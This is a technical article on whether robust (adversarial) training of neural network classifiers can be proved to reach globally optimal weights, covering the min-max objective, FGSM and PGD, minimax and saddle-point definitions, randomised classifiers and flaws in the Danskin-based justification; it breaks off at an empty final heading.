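# Global optimality claims in robust neural network training

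## The robust training problem

A neural network that classifies an image correctly can fail on a copy with changes too small for a person to notice. Robust training tries to choose weights for the network that prevent this. It minimises the error on the training examples after an imagined adversary has altered each one in the most damaging way that a fixed limit allows, whereas ordinary training uses the unaltered examples. The usual robust training methods find weights that work fairly well, but they don't guarantee that these are the best. A global optimality claim is an assertion, normally a theorem, that a procedure finds the best possible weights. Researchers have proved such claims for special kinds of network, for extremely wide networks, and for objectives used in place of the original one.

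Small, simple models also have this weakness. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested a handwritten-digit classifier with no hidden layers, changing each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its wrong answers.

### Classifiers and losses

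A classifier network is a function f_θ, where θ stands for all its weights. The input x is a list of d numbers, such as pixel values. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the network can output a single number whose sign is the predicted class. The product y·f_θ(x), called the margin, is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. With K classes, the network produces K scores, which a standard formula turns into probabilities.

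A loss ℓ maps an output and a label to a penalty. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Gradient methods cannot use it because it is flat everywhere except where it jumps. Training therefore uses a smoother substitute. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − margin), which reaches zero only once the margin is at least 1. Cross-entropy is −log₂ of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class; with two classes it is also called logistic loss. Both are always at least as large as the 0-1 loss, so reducing the average of either lowers an upper bound on the error rate.

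A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so the graph is shaped like a bowl. Any local minimum of a convex function is global. A concave function is shaped like an upside-down bowl, and any local maximum is global. Minimising a convex function and maximising a concave one are the tractable cases.

### The objective

Robust training solves

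min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Robust training is a min-max problem over n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ. The vector δᵢ is the change the adversary makes to xᵢ. The changes allowed to an input form its perturbation set, and the budget ε limits their size. With the weights θ fixed, the inner maximisation finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss on each example. The average of these n worst losses is the robust loss, which depends only on θ, and the outer problem is to find the θ that minimises it. The adversary moves second, with full knowledge of the weights, and attacks each example separately.

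The bars around δᵢ denote a norm, which measures the size of the change, and the choice of norm affects the problem substantially. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, while the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows all of them to change by 8/255 at once, which gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 8/255 would limit that length to 8/255, or about 0.03, which allows almost no change to the image.

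*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made this formulation standard, defines the objective using an expectation over the whole population of possible inputs. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) uses the average over n examples, as above. The whole population is never available, so computation always runs on a sample. A proof that some θ minimises the sample average therefore applies only to those n examples. How well the same weights perform on new inputs is a separate, statistical question.

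A second gap lies between the robust loss and what a user presumably cares about, the robust error, which is the share of examples that some allowed perturbation causes the network to misclassify. (Robust accuracy is the remaining share.) Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy need not produce an error, even when another one does. Suppose there are ten classes and the first is correct. One perturbation leads to probabilities of 0.11 for the first class, 0.09 for the second and 0.10 for each of the rest. The prediction is still right, and the loss is −log₂ 0.11, about 3.2. Another perturbation leads to 0.49 for the first class and 0.51 for the second. The prediction is wrong, but the loss is only about 1.03. An adversary maximising cross-entropy therefore picks the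 first perturbation and misses the error.

Robey and colleagues conclude that the substitution voids all guarantees. That seems too strong if the inner maximisation is exact, because the highest loss over the perturbation set is at least the loss at any misclassified point, so a robust loss near zero still rules out errors. However, a high robust loss may occur without any errors, and counting errors at the loss-maximising point can make a network look safer than it is. They propose that the adversary instead maximise the score of each wrong class minus the score of the correct one. An error exists exactly when the largest of these differences is positive. The problem does not arise with two classes and a single output, because hinge and logistic loss both fall as the margin rises, so the lowest margin gives the highest loss.

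### One round of adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard heuristic for this objective, and Feng and Paudice (2026) still describe it as the de facto approach in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. It alternates between approximately solving the inner maximisation and taking one step to update the weights.

The cheapest inner step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It treats the loss as if it were linear in the input near x. A linear function over an ℓ∞ box is highest at a corner, so the method jumps straight there:

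δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ)

Here ∇ₓ ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function applies to each coordinate separately. The attack requires one gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM losses, and the error of one digit classifier on FGSM examples dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Mądry and colleagues replaced the single jump with projected gradient descent on the negative loss (PGD), which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. They also trained on the perturbed examples alone. One round goes like this:

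1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. Start each one at a random point of its perturbation set.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and move every coordinate by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign. If a coordinate ends up more than ε from its original value, clip it back. Repeat this a set number of times.
4. Hold the perturbed inputs fixed, compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, and take one ordinary training step downhill.

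For MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. For CIFAR-10, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, they used ε = 8 and 7 steps of size 2. A classical theorem of Danskin justifies step 4 by showing that the gradient at a true inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the robust loss. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. They acknowledged that they had neither, and relied on the steady decrease in loss in their experiments.

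The strength of the search in step 3 makes a large difference. Their wide CIFAR-10 network, trained on FGSM examples, correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed test images, more than the 90.3% it classified correctly without perturbation. Its accuracy against PGD was 0.0%, because it had fitted the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. The same architecture trained with PGD reached 87.3% on unaltered images, 50.0% against a 7-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step one. The last two figures come from the same weights and differ only in the search used, so each is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

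The better search takes longer. In experiments reported in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 28 seconds with ordinary training, 53 with FGSM and 288 with PGD. Training with five ascent steps instead of one raised the network's score against a 20-step attack from 23.7% to 47.9%, while training with twenty steps raised it only to 48.3%. This plateau suggests that a few steps are enough to get most of the benefit, but it is weak evidence that the search finds the true maximum, because the attack used for scoring was also PGD.

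### A linear classifier, worked by hand

For one kind of classifier no search is necessary. Let f(x) = w·x + b, with a weight wⱼ for each input coordinate, and give the adversary an ℓ∞ budget ε. After a perturbation δ the margin is

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ)

Only the last term depends on δ, and it is a sum with one term per coordinate. The adversary can therefore treat the coordinates one at a time. The most damaging choice is δⱼ = −ε·y·sign(wⱼ), which lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ|. Summing over the coordinates gives the worst margin:

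y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

A linear classifier with weights w = (3, −1) and bias b = −1 gives the point x = (1, 0.5), labeled y = +1, a clean margin of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and zero hinge loss. With ε = 0.25, the adversary moves x to (0.75, 0.75), which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.25 × 4 = 1 to 0.5 and raises the hinge loss to 0.5. With ε = 0.4, the worst margin is −0.1 and the classifier mislabels the perturbed point. The same argument holds under an ℓ2 budget, with the Euclidean length of w in place of ‖w‖₁.

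Tiny changes to many pixels add up in a linear classifier's output. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM is exact here because the loss depends on the input only through a linear function.

Putting the worst margin into the hinge loss removes the inner maximisation altogether:

min over w, b of (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖₁)

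This problem is convex. The term with yᵢ is linear in w and b, the norm is convex, and adding convex functions, averaging them or taking the larger of two gives a convex function. Introducing an extra variable for each |wⱼ| and each example's loss turns the problem into a linear program, which off-the-shelf software can solve to global optimality. Convexity also follows more generally, without the closed form, because the hinge loss is convex in the weights for any fixed δ and the maximum of any collection of convex functions is convex.

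The inner maximisation, however, is not concave even here, because the hinge loss of a linear classifier is convex in δ. It is still tractable because the loss falls as the margin rises and the margin is linear in δ, so the loss can be maximised by minimising a linear function.

Ribeiro and colleagues extend the closed form to other norms and show that robust training of linear models is convex for logistic and squared loss as well. The convex problem can still be slow to solve. On a genetic dataset of 504 wheat lines, a general-purpose convex solver had not finished after a day, while their purpose-built one took under five minutes. Feng and Paudice prove that for plain gradient descent on the robust logistic loss, given any positive budget and any number of steps T, there is a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above its lowest value by an amount that depends only on the budget.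 On any one dataset that a linear classifier can separate robustly, the loss does approach its lowest value, but no single number of steps is enough to bring it close on all such datasets.

### Adding a hidden layer

The simplest network beyond a linear classifier has one hidden layer of m neurons. Each neuron computes a linear function of the input and passes it through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

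f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, uⱼ·x + cⱼ)

The hidden weights are uⱼ and cⱼ, and the output weights are aⱼ. The lowest margin still gives the highest hinge loss, but it can no longer be found by minimizing over each coordinate of δ separately, because the output is no longer one linear function of δ.

Gradient-based attacks can miss an adversarial example even in a network with one input and two neurons. Let f(x) = max(0, x) + 3·max(0, −x) − 1, and take the input x = 0.1 with label y = −1 and ε = 0.5. The output is −0.9, so the prediction is correct, and an adversary must raise the output above zero to cause an error. The slope at 0.1 is +1, so FGSM moves the input right to 0.6, where the output is −0.4 and the prediction is still correct. To the left of zero, however, the other neuron activates and the output rises three times as fast, reaching 0.2 at x = −0.4, which is an error. PGD with small steps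 finds this error if its random start is left of zero, which happens 40% of the time. From any start right of zero, it climbs to 0.6 and stays there.

The output is linear over a region of inputs where the same neurons are on. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) describes how a linear program finds the best point in one such region. The difficulty is the number of regions, since m neurons can have as many as 2ᵐ combinations of on and off.

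The outer problem is non-convex for a separate reason. Suppose a network has one neuron, f(x) = a·max(0, u·x), and is trained on one example with x = 1 and y = −1. The weights (a, u) = (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give an output of 0 and a hinge loss of 1. Halfway between them, (1, 1) gives an output of 1 and a loss of 2. Convexity would require a loss of at most 1 there, so the loss is not convex in the weights, even without an adversary. The result that a maximum of convex functions is convex therefore does not apply to the robust loss, because the functions being maximized are not convex.

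Either difficulty can occur without the other. Freezing the hidden weights and training only the aⱼ makes the robust loss convex again, but evaluating it still requires searching all those regions. Setting ε to zero removes the inner search and leaves ordinary training. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) note in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that ordinary training of ReLU networks can have local minima that are not global, and they say adversarial training makes the non-convexity worse.

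## What a global optimum means in a min-max problem

In ordinary minimisation, a global optimum is a point where the function takes its lowest value. Robust training minimises the loss over the weights while maximising it over the perturbations, and researchers have defined an optimum for such problems in several ways. The definitions agree if the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the perturbations. The loss of a neural network generally meets neither condition, so a proof that a method reaches one kind of optimum may not show that it reaches the others.

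### Minimax points and saddle points

Let f(θ, δ) be the average training loss at weights θ when the adversary applies the perturbations δ, with one δᵢ for each example. (The network's output keeps its subscript, f_θ(x).) The value function gives the highest loss the adversary can reach at each θ:

φ(θ) = max over δ of f(θ, δ)

This is the robust loss, since the adversary attacks each example separately. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, call a pair (θ\*, δ\*) a global minimax point, or Stackelberg equilibrium, if every allowed θ and δ satisfy

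f(θ\*, δ) ≤ f(θ\*, δ\*) ≤ max over δ′ of f(θ, δ′)

The left inequality makes δ\* a worst perturbation for θ\*, and the right one makes θ\* a minimiser of φ. A saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, satisfies

f(θ\*, δ) ≤ f(θ\*, δ\*) ≤ f(θ, δ\*)

The two definitions differ only on the right-hand side. At a saddle point, the loss at θ\* must be no higher than the loss at any other θ under the same perturbation δ\*, whereas at a global minimax point, the comparison uses the worst perturbation for each other θ.

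Take f(θ, δ) = (θ − δ)², with θ and δ both between −1 and 1. The learner chooses θ to minimize f, and the adversary chooses δ to maximize it. For a given θ, the adversary picks whichever end of the interval is farther away, so the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = (1 + |θ|)². This is lowest at θ = 0, where it equals 1 and is attained at both δ = 1 and δ = −1. The pairs (0, 1) and (0, −1) are therefore global minimax points, and the min-max value is 1. If the adversary has to move first, the learner can set θ = δ, so the max-min value is 0.

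The max-min value can never exceed the min-max value, a fact known as weak duality. A saddle point requires the two to be equal, as Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022) explain in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, so this example has none. We can also see this by following the moves from (0, 1). The learner gains by moving to 1, the adversary then gains by jumping to −1, the learner follows, and the cycle never ends.

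### Why the order of moves matters

Jin and colleagues classify adversarial training as a sequential game because the adversary moves second. This matches deployment, where the weights are fixed and an attacker can study them. The max-min value instead applies when the attacker commits to a perturbation and the learner retrains afterwards. In the example, the learner would then suffer no loss, but that doesn't help someone who has to release θ first. Robust training therefore calls for a global minimax point. A saddle point would also suffice because every saddle point is a global minimax point, but the best weights may exist even when there is no saddle point.

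A classifier with the lowest worst-case error, which is the global optimum, can exist even when the game between classifier and adversary has no Nash equilibrium. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, modelled binary classification as a game in which the adversary incurs a small penalty, either for the share of points it moves or for the average distance it moves them. They proved that this game has no Nash equilibrium between a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attack, and concluded that no deterministic classifier ensures optimal robustness against every attack. Their proof shows that, for any deterministic classifier, some other classifier does better against the first one's worst attack. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) cites proofs that, when there is no penalty, a classifier with the lowest worst-case error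 always exists among all binary classifiers. The lack of an equilibrium also depends on the penalty. Without it, Pinot and colleagues show a trivial equilibrium for two overlapping bell curves, where the adversary shifts each class towards the other and the boundary halfway between them remains the best reply.

### Local optima and stationary points

Finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, so gradient methods usually aim for a weaker kind of solution. At a local minimax point (θ\*, δ\*), as Jin and colleagues define it, δ\* is a local maximum of the loss at θ\*, and θ\* is a local minimum of the highest loss over perturbations within a distance r of δ\*, for every small enough r. The adversary can respond to a change in the weights only with a perturbation near δ\*.

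The function f(θ, δ) = −θ² + 5θδ − δ² has a local minimax point at (0, 0) that is not a local saddle point. With δ held at 0, any change in θ lowers the loss, which rules out a saddle point. But the adversary can respond to that change with δ = 2.5θ, which raises the loss to 5.25θ², so the learner is better off keeping θ at 0.

Stationarity is weaker still, requiring only that both gradients are zero or, at the edge of the allowed region, that neither side can improve to first order by a small move. The next table lists sufficient conditions for existence and the implications between the notions, most of which Jin and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues prove. In the table, "compact" means closed and bounded.

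| Kind of point | Certain to exist if | Is then also |
|---|---|---|
| Saddle | f is continuous, convex in θ and concave in δ, on compact convex sets | global minimax, local minimax and stationary |
| Global minimax | f is continuous, on compact sets | possibly none of the others |
| Local minimax | f is smooth and strongly concave in δ, on compact convex sets | stationary |
| Stationary | f is smooth, on compact convex sets | possibly none of the others |

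The second row is surprising because in ordinary minimisation every global minimum is also a local minimum. The function (θ − δ)² shows how this fails in a min-max problem. At the global minimax point (0, 1), the slope of the loss in θ is −2, so the point is not stationary. A small increase in θ lowers the loss while the adversary stays near 1, and a local definition ignores the adversary's better reply at −1 because it is too far away. The function has no local minimax points at all. Its stationary points are the pairs with θ = δ, where the loss is as low as possible and the adversary therefore does worst. A method that stopped at (1, 1) would report a loss of 0, but the robust loss there is φ(1) = 4, the highest in the range.

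Convergence theorems for min-max problems do not necessarily guarantee a global optimum. Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, give a method that reaches approximately stationary points, and they state that the inner point need not even be a local maximum. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) proves convergence to calm local minimax points. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023) introduced this subclass of local minimax points, in which the adversary's neighbourhood is at most a constant multiple of the size of the learner's, in *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems*. One of the 2026 paper's theorems establishes "almost-sure global convergence", provided that every stationary point is nondegenerate and at least one calm local minimax point exists. "Global" here refers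 to where the method may start, and the point it reaches is still only a local optimum.

### When no weights attain the minimum

Perturbation sets are normally compact, but weights usually have no limit on their size, so the guarantee that a global minimax point exists does not apply. With cross-entropy loss, there may be no such point when the data is very easy to classify.

The linear classifier from the earlier worked example has a worst margin of 0.5 on its one training point when ε = 0.25. Multiplying w and b by a positive number c multiplies the worst margin by c, so the worst cross-entropy becomes log₂(1 + e^(−0.5c)), which is 0.68 at c = 1 and 0.0097 at c = 10. The loss keeps falling towards 0 as c grows, so the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the robust loss is 0, but no weights attain it. The same happens with any robustly separable data, meaning data that some network in the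 class classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, because scaling up a network's output layer scales up all its margins.

Strictly, then, this problem has no global minimax point, and a claim to have found the globally optimal weights is false however good the classifier is. The practical cost is small, since every positive c gives the same predictions and zero robust error. There are several ways to make the claim meaningful:

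- Use the hinge loss, which reaches zero at c = 2.
- Cap the size of the weights. A minimum then exists, but it depends on the cap.
- Add a penalty on large weights, which also gives a minimum but changes the objective.
- Keep the original problem and claim only that the robust loss is within some tolerance of the infimum.

### What a claim has to specify

Researchers who claim global optimality therefore have to state which objective they mean. A claim that holds for a surrogate objective, such as an upper bound on the robust loss, may not hold for the robust loss itself, and a claim that holds for the robust loss may not hold for robust error. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) contains a distribution that illustrates the difference between robust loss and robust error. Half of the data sit at x = 0 with label −1, a quarter at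 x = −1 and a quarter at x = 1, both with label +1, and the adversary can move any point by up to 1. The lowest robust error a deterministic classifier can achieve is 1/2, by always predicting the same label. The lowest robust hinge loss is 1. A function that outputs −η for x between −1/2 and 1/2 and +η elsewhere, with η tiny and positive, has a robust hinge loss of 1 + η, which is close to the minimum. But its robust error is 1, because the adversary can push every point across a boundary.

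The trouble arises because two quite different classifiers are optimal here. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) states the general condition for a family of losses that includes hinge and logistic loss. Driving the surrogate to its minimum is guaranteed to minimise robust error if and only if the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique, meaning that any classifier lying between two optimal ones is also optimal. That result concerns all possible functions. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) notes that when the search is restricted to a particular class, the function that minimises the surrogate within that class may not minimise the true loss within it.

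Anyone claiming global optimality also has to state whether the claim concerns the training sample or the population, because even the optimal values can differ. If training points with different labels are more than 2ε apart, some classifier has zero robust error on the sample, even when the classes overlap in the population and every classifier therefore has positive robust error there.

A global optimum also depends on the class of classifiers searched, which might be all networks of one architecture, networks of any width, or all functions. Enlarging the class can only lower the infimum or leave it unchanged, so a global optimum in a small class may be mediocre in a larger one. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) proves that an equilibrium exists for networks of a given structure. If the loss is the highest wrong-class score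 minus the correct score, the equilibrium network has the highest robust accuracy of any network with that structure. This existence result does not guarantee that training will find the network.

Changing the perturbation set can move the optimum. For the loss (θ − δ)², narrowing the range of δ from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0.5] shifts the best θ from 0 to −0.25 and reduces the lowest robust loss from 1 to 0.5625. Weights that are optimal for one perturbation budget or norm may therefore not be optimal for another.

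Finally, a claim needs a tolerance. The natural measure is the optimality gap of the trained weights θ̂:

φ(θ̂) − inf over θ of φ(θ)

Both terms are hard to compute. An attack such as PGD gives only a lower bound on φ(θ̂), so using it in the formula can make the gap look smaller than it is. The second term requires a lower bound that holds for every θ in the class. Weak duality provides one in principle, because the global minimum over the weights for fixed perturbations cannot exceed the infimum of φ. But this bound may be useless, as in the (θ − δ)² example, where every fixed δ gives a bound of 0 and the true value is 1.

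### Randomised classifiers

A randomised classifier picks one of several classifiers at random for each prediction. The adversary knows the probabilities but not which classifier will be drawn. The robust error is the highest chance of a mistake that the adversary can force on each example, averaged over the data. Allowing randomised classifiers enlarges the class being optimised over, which can change the optimum substantially.

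Meunier and colleagues illustrate this with their three-point distribution. One classifier predicts +1 only to the left of −1/2, and another predicts +1 only to the right of 1/2. Each has a robust error of 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin flip lowers the robust error to 3/4, because the adversary has to move the point at 0 either left or right, and either move fools only one of them.

But always predicting −1 has a robust error of 1/2, so the mixture is optimal only among mixtures of those two classifiers. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that for every binary mixture, some deterministic classifier has a robust error at least as low. If h(x) is the probability that the mixture predicts +1 at x, each threshold α gives a deterministic classifier that predicts +1 wherever h(x) exceeds α. For a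 mixture of finitely many classifiers, the robust error equals the average robust error of these threshold classifiers over all α between 0 and 1, so at least one of them does as well as the mixture. In the three-point example, thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier with robust error 1, thresholds of 1/2 and above give the one that always predicts −1, with robust error 1/2, and the average is 3/4.

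Randomising over all binary classifiers therefore does not reduce the robust error, but randomising over a restricted class can reduce it a lot. The same paper gives a four-point example in which the best linear classifier has a robust error of 1/3 and a mixture of two linear classifiers has 1/4. Its most extreme example has a single data point, which lies at distance exactly ε from the boundary of every classifier in the class. Each classifier misclassifies the point under exactly one perturbation, different for each classifier, so each has a robust error of 1. A uniform mixture of all the classifiers has a robust error of 0.

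With more than two classes, a randomised classifier can have a lower robust error than every deterministic one. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) place five equally likely points in a ring, each with its own label, so that each point's perturbation set overlaps only those of its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier can't protect two neighbours because it can give only one label in their overlap. It can therefore protect at most two of the five points, so its robust error is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can split each overlap evenly between the two labels, which gives every point a 1/2 chance of a correct prediction and a robust error of 1/2. They also construct distributions where the difference between the two optima approaches 1/2.

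Randomisation can also create a saddle point in a game that lacks one. Meunier and colleagues prove that if both sides can randomise, the min-max and max-min values coincide for any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition. An exact equilibrium exists if the set of weights is compact and the loss is suitably continuous in them; otherwise, approximate equilibria exist for any desired tolerance. Only the adversary needs to randomise when the loss is convex in the weights, as (θ − δ)² is. If the adversary chooses between −1 and 1 by a fair coin, the expected loss is θ² + 1, and the learner's best reply is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. The game now has a saddle point, although the best θ and its robust loss are the same as before. Since the expected loss is at least 1 for every θ, no θ can have a robust loss below 1, so the optimality gap at θ = 0 is zero. No single δ gives this lower bound.

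The experimental gains from randomisation are less certain than the theorems. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy for their mixture under a PGD attack adapted to it, against 42% for adversarial training. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that later work found existing methods of this kind more vulnerable than first claimed.

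Meunier and colleagues prove a narrow global optimality claim for one of their algorithms. The algorithm takes L fixed classifiers and adjusts only the probabilities of drawing them, which makes the robust loss on the training sample convex. After T steps, the best mixture found is within 2η + 2M√L/√T of the lowest robust loss of any mixture of those classifiers, where M is an upper bound on the loss and η is the error allowed in the inner maximisation. With four classifiers, the 0-1 loss and 10,000 steps, the second term is 0.04. The guarantee assumes a procedure that solves the inner maximisation to within η, a problem they describe as usually NP-hard. It does not apply to the heuristic they used for CIFAR-10, which also trains the networks. That heuristic improved on ordinary adversarial training by a little over one percentage point, and with two networks it took about four times as long.

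## Why adversarial training carries no guarantee of global optimality

Adversarial training alternates between searching for a damaging perturbation and making a small update to the weights. A proof that it reaches a global optimum would have to show that the search finds the worst perturbation, that the resulting update lowers the robust loss, and that repeated updates eventually reach the lowest possible loss. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. Complexity theory also makes it unlikely that any other efficient method would work on every problem of this form. Adversarial training may still find good weights, and may sometimes find the best ones, but it does not guarantee a global optimum.

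### Missing the worst perturbation

The loss is not concave in the input, so gradient-based attacks may end at perturbations far from the worst, as Robey notes. Mądry and colleagues argued from experiments that PGD still does well. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set but with nearly equal losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses, but conceded that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist.

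Longer searches found more errors in their own networks. Their MNIST network classified 93.2% of test digits correctly under a 40-step attack from one starting point, and 89.3% under a 100-step attack from 20 starting points. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, also tried Square attack, which uses random search and no gradients. Their MNIST networks, trained with ε = 0.4, had a robust error of 8.58% under the PGD attack used in training, 15.18% under a version of PGD that tunes its own step size, and 19.58% under Square attack. The training attack therefore missed more than half of the errors that Square attack found, and in most of those cases it presumably missed a higher loss too. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where one network's robust error was 55.00% under the training attack and 57.26% under the strongest of the other attacks.

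*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a substantially suboptimal perturbation can make the weight update misleading. The update can even increase the robust loss, as a small example shows. Suppose the adversary has only two options, which give losses of 1 + θ and 2 − θ when θ is near 0. At θ = 0 the worst loss is 2, from the second option. If the search finds only the first option, the gradient is +1, and training lowers θ, say to −0.1. The first option's loss falls from 1 to 0.9, but the robust loss rises from 2 to 2.1.

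Mądry and colleagues answered this worry by pointing out that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller perturbation set, so a step based on it makes progress against an adversary confined to that set. In the example, though, this progress makes the network worse against an adversary that can use the full set.

### Danskin's theorem and a false corollary

Suppose now that the search is exact. The usual justification for the weight step is that the gradient at a worst perturbation points uphill on the robust loss, so its negative must point downhill. This is a misreading of a theorem that Danskin proved in 1966. The theorem assumes that the perturbation set is compact and that the loss f(θ, δ) is differentiable in the weights, with a gradient that varies continuously in both arguments. Under those conditions,

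φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S\*(θ) of h · ∇_θ f(θ, δ)

φ′(θ; h) is the rate at which the robust loss φ changes as the weights start to move from θ in the direction h, and S\*(θ) is the set of worst perturbations at θ. When several perturbations tie for worst, their losses can change at different rates, and φ changes at the highest of those rates. If there is only one worst perturbation, φ is differentiable at θ and its gradient is the gradient of the loss at that perturbation.

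In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that, for any worst perturbation with a non-zero gradient g, the direction −g lowers the robust loss. They proved this corollary by setting h = g in Danskin's formula and noting that the maximum is at least g · g, which is positive, so φ rises in the direction +g. It doesn't follow that φ falls in the direction −g, because where φ has a kink, the slope backwards may not be the negative of the slope forwards.

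*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a gradient step computed at a worst perturbation can raise the robust loss whatever the learning rate. Their co-author Cevher gives a simple counterexample in a 2023 university lecture, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. The maximum of θδ over |δ| ≤ 1 is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a worst perturbation, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1 with respect to θ. According to the corollary, decreasing θ should then lower the maximum, but it raises |θ|.

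One could object that θ = 0 is already the minimum there, so no direction would have helped. A case with two weights avoids this objection. Let

L(θ, δ) = θ₂ + 0.5θ₁ + 1.5δθ₁, with |δ| ≤ 1

where L stands for a loss up to an added constant and so may be negative. The adversary gives δ the same sign as θ₁, so the robust loss is θ₂ + 0.5θ₁ + 1.5|θ₁|. At θ₁ = 0 the perturbation has no effect, and every δ is a worst one. If the search returns δ = 1, the gradient is (2, 1), and the recommended step is −t(2, 1) for some step size t. This step changes θ₁ to −2t and lowers θ₂ by t. The three terms of the robust loss change by −t, −t and +3t, so it rises by t, however small t is. Moving by t in the direction (0, −1) would have lowered it by t.

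The problem arises because several perturbations maximise the loss, not because of non-convexity, since L is linear in the weights for a fixed perturbation and linear in the perturbation for fixed weights. The step lowers the loss at δ = 1 by 5t but raises it at δ = −1 by t, so the adversary switches to δ = −1. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this flaw, in which making a model less sensitive to one adversarial example can make it more sensitive to others.

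A step that raises the robust loss does not necessarily stop training from making progress. If the same procedure continues from θ = (0, 0), it recovers within two steps:

| | Worst δ used | θ₁ | θ₂ | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1 | 1 | −2t | −t | t |
| Step 2 | −1 | −t | −2t | −t |
| Step 3 | −1 | 0 | −3t | −3t |

After three steps, the robust loss is as low as if every step had gone straight down. The robust loss in this example is convex, and classical theory guarantees that such steps approach the lowest value of a convex function if their size shrinks suitably. A neural network's robust loss is not convex, so the theory does not guarantee that training will reach a global optimum.

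Exact ties are probably rare during training, but near-ties also cause problems. At θ₁ = 0.01, the worst perturbation in the example is unique and Danskin's theorem gives a descent direction, but any t above 0.03 overshoots the kink and raises the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues found many distant maxima with nearly equal losses, which suggests that near-ties are common. In slides for a talk on the work of Robey and colleagues, Cevher likewise reports that perturbations of the same image optimised from different starting points stay well apart.

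Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It finds several adversarial examples for each input and steps against the shortest weighted average of their gradients. In the example above, the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). Their shortest weighted average is (0, 1), one third of the first plus two thirds of the second, so the steepest descent direction is (0, −1). The method still depends on finding the relevant perturbations.

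DDi has had mixed experimental results. On CIFAR-10, for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a layer that standardises each neuron's values across a batch), it increased robustness faster early in training and was more stable than PGD training. For networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, PGD training did better, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this. Cevher says in the lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. The counterexample therefore invalidates a proof but does not show that PGD training works badly.

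### Alternating play that never settles

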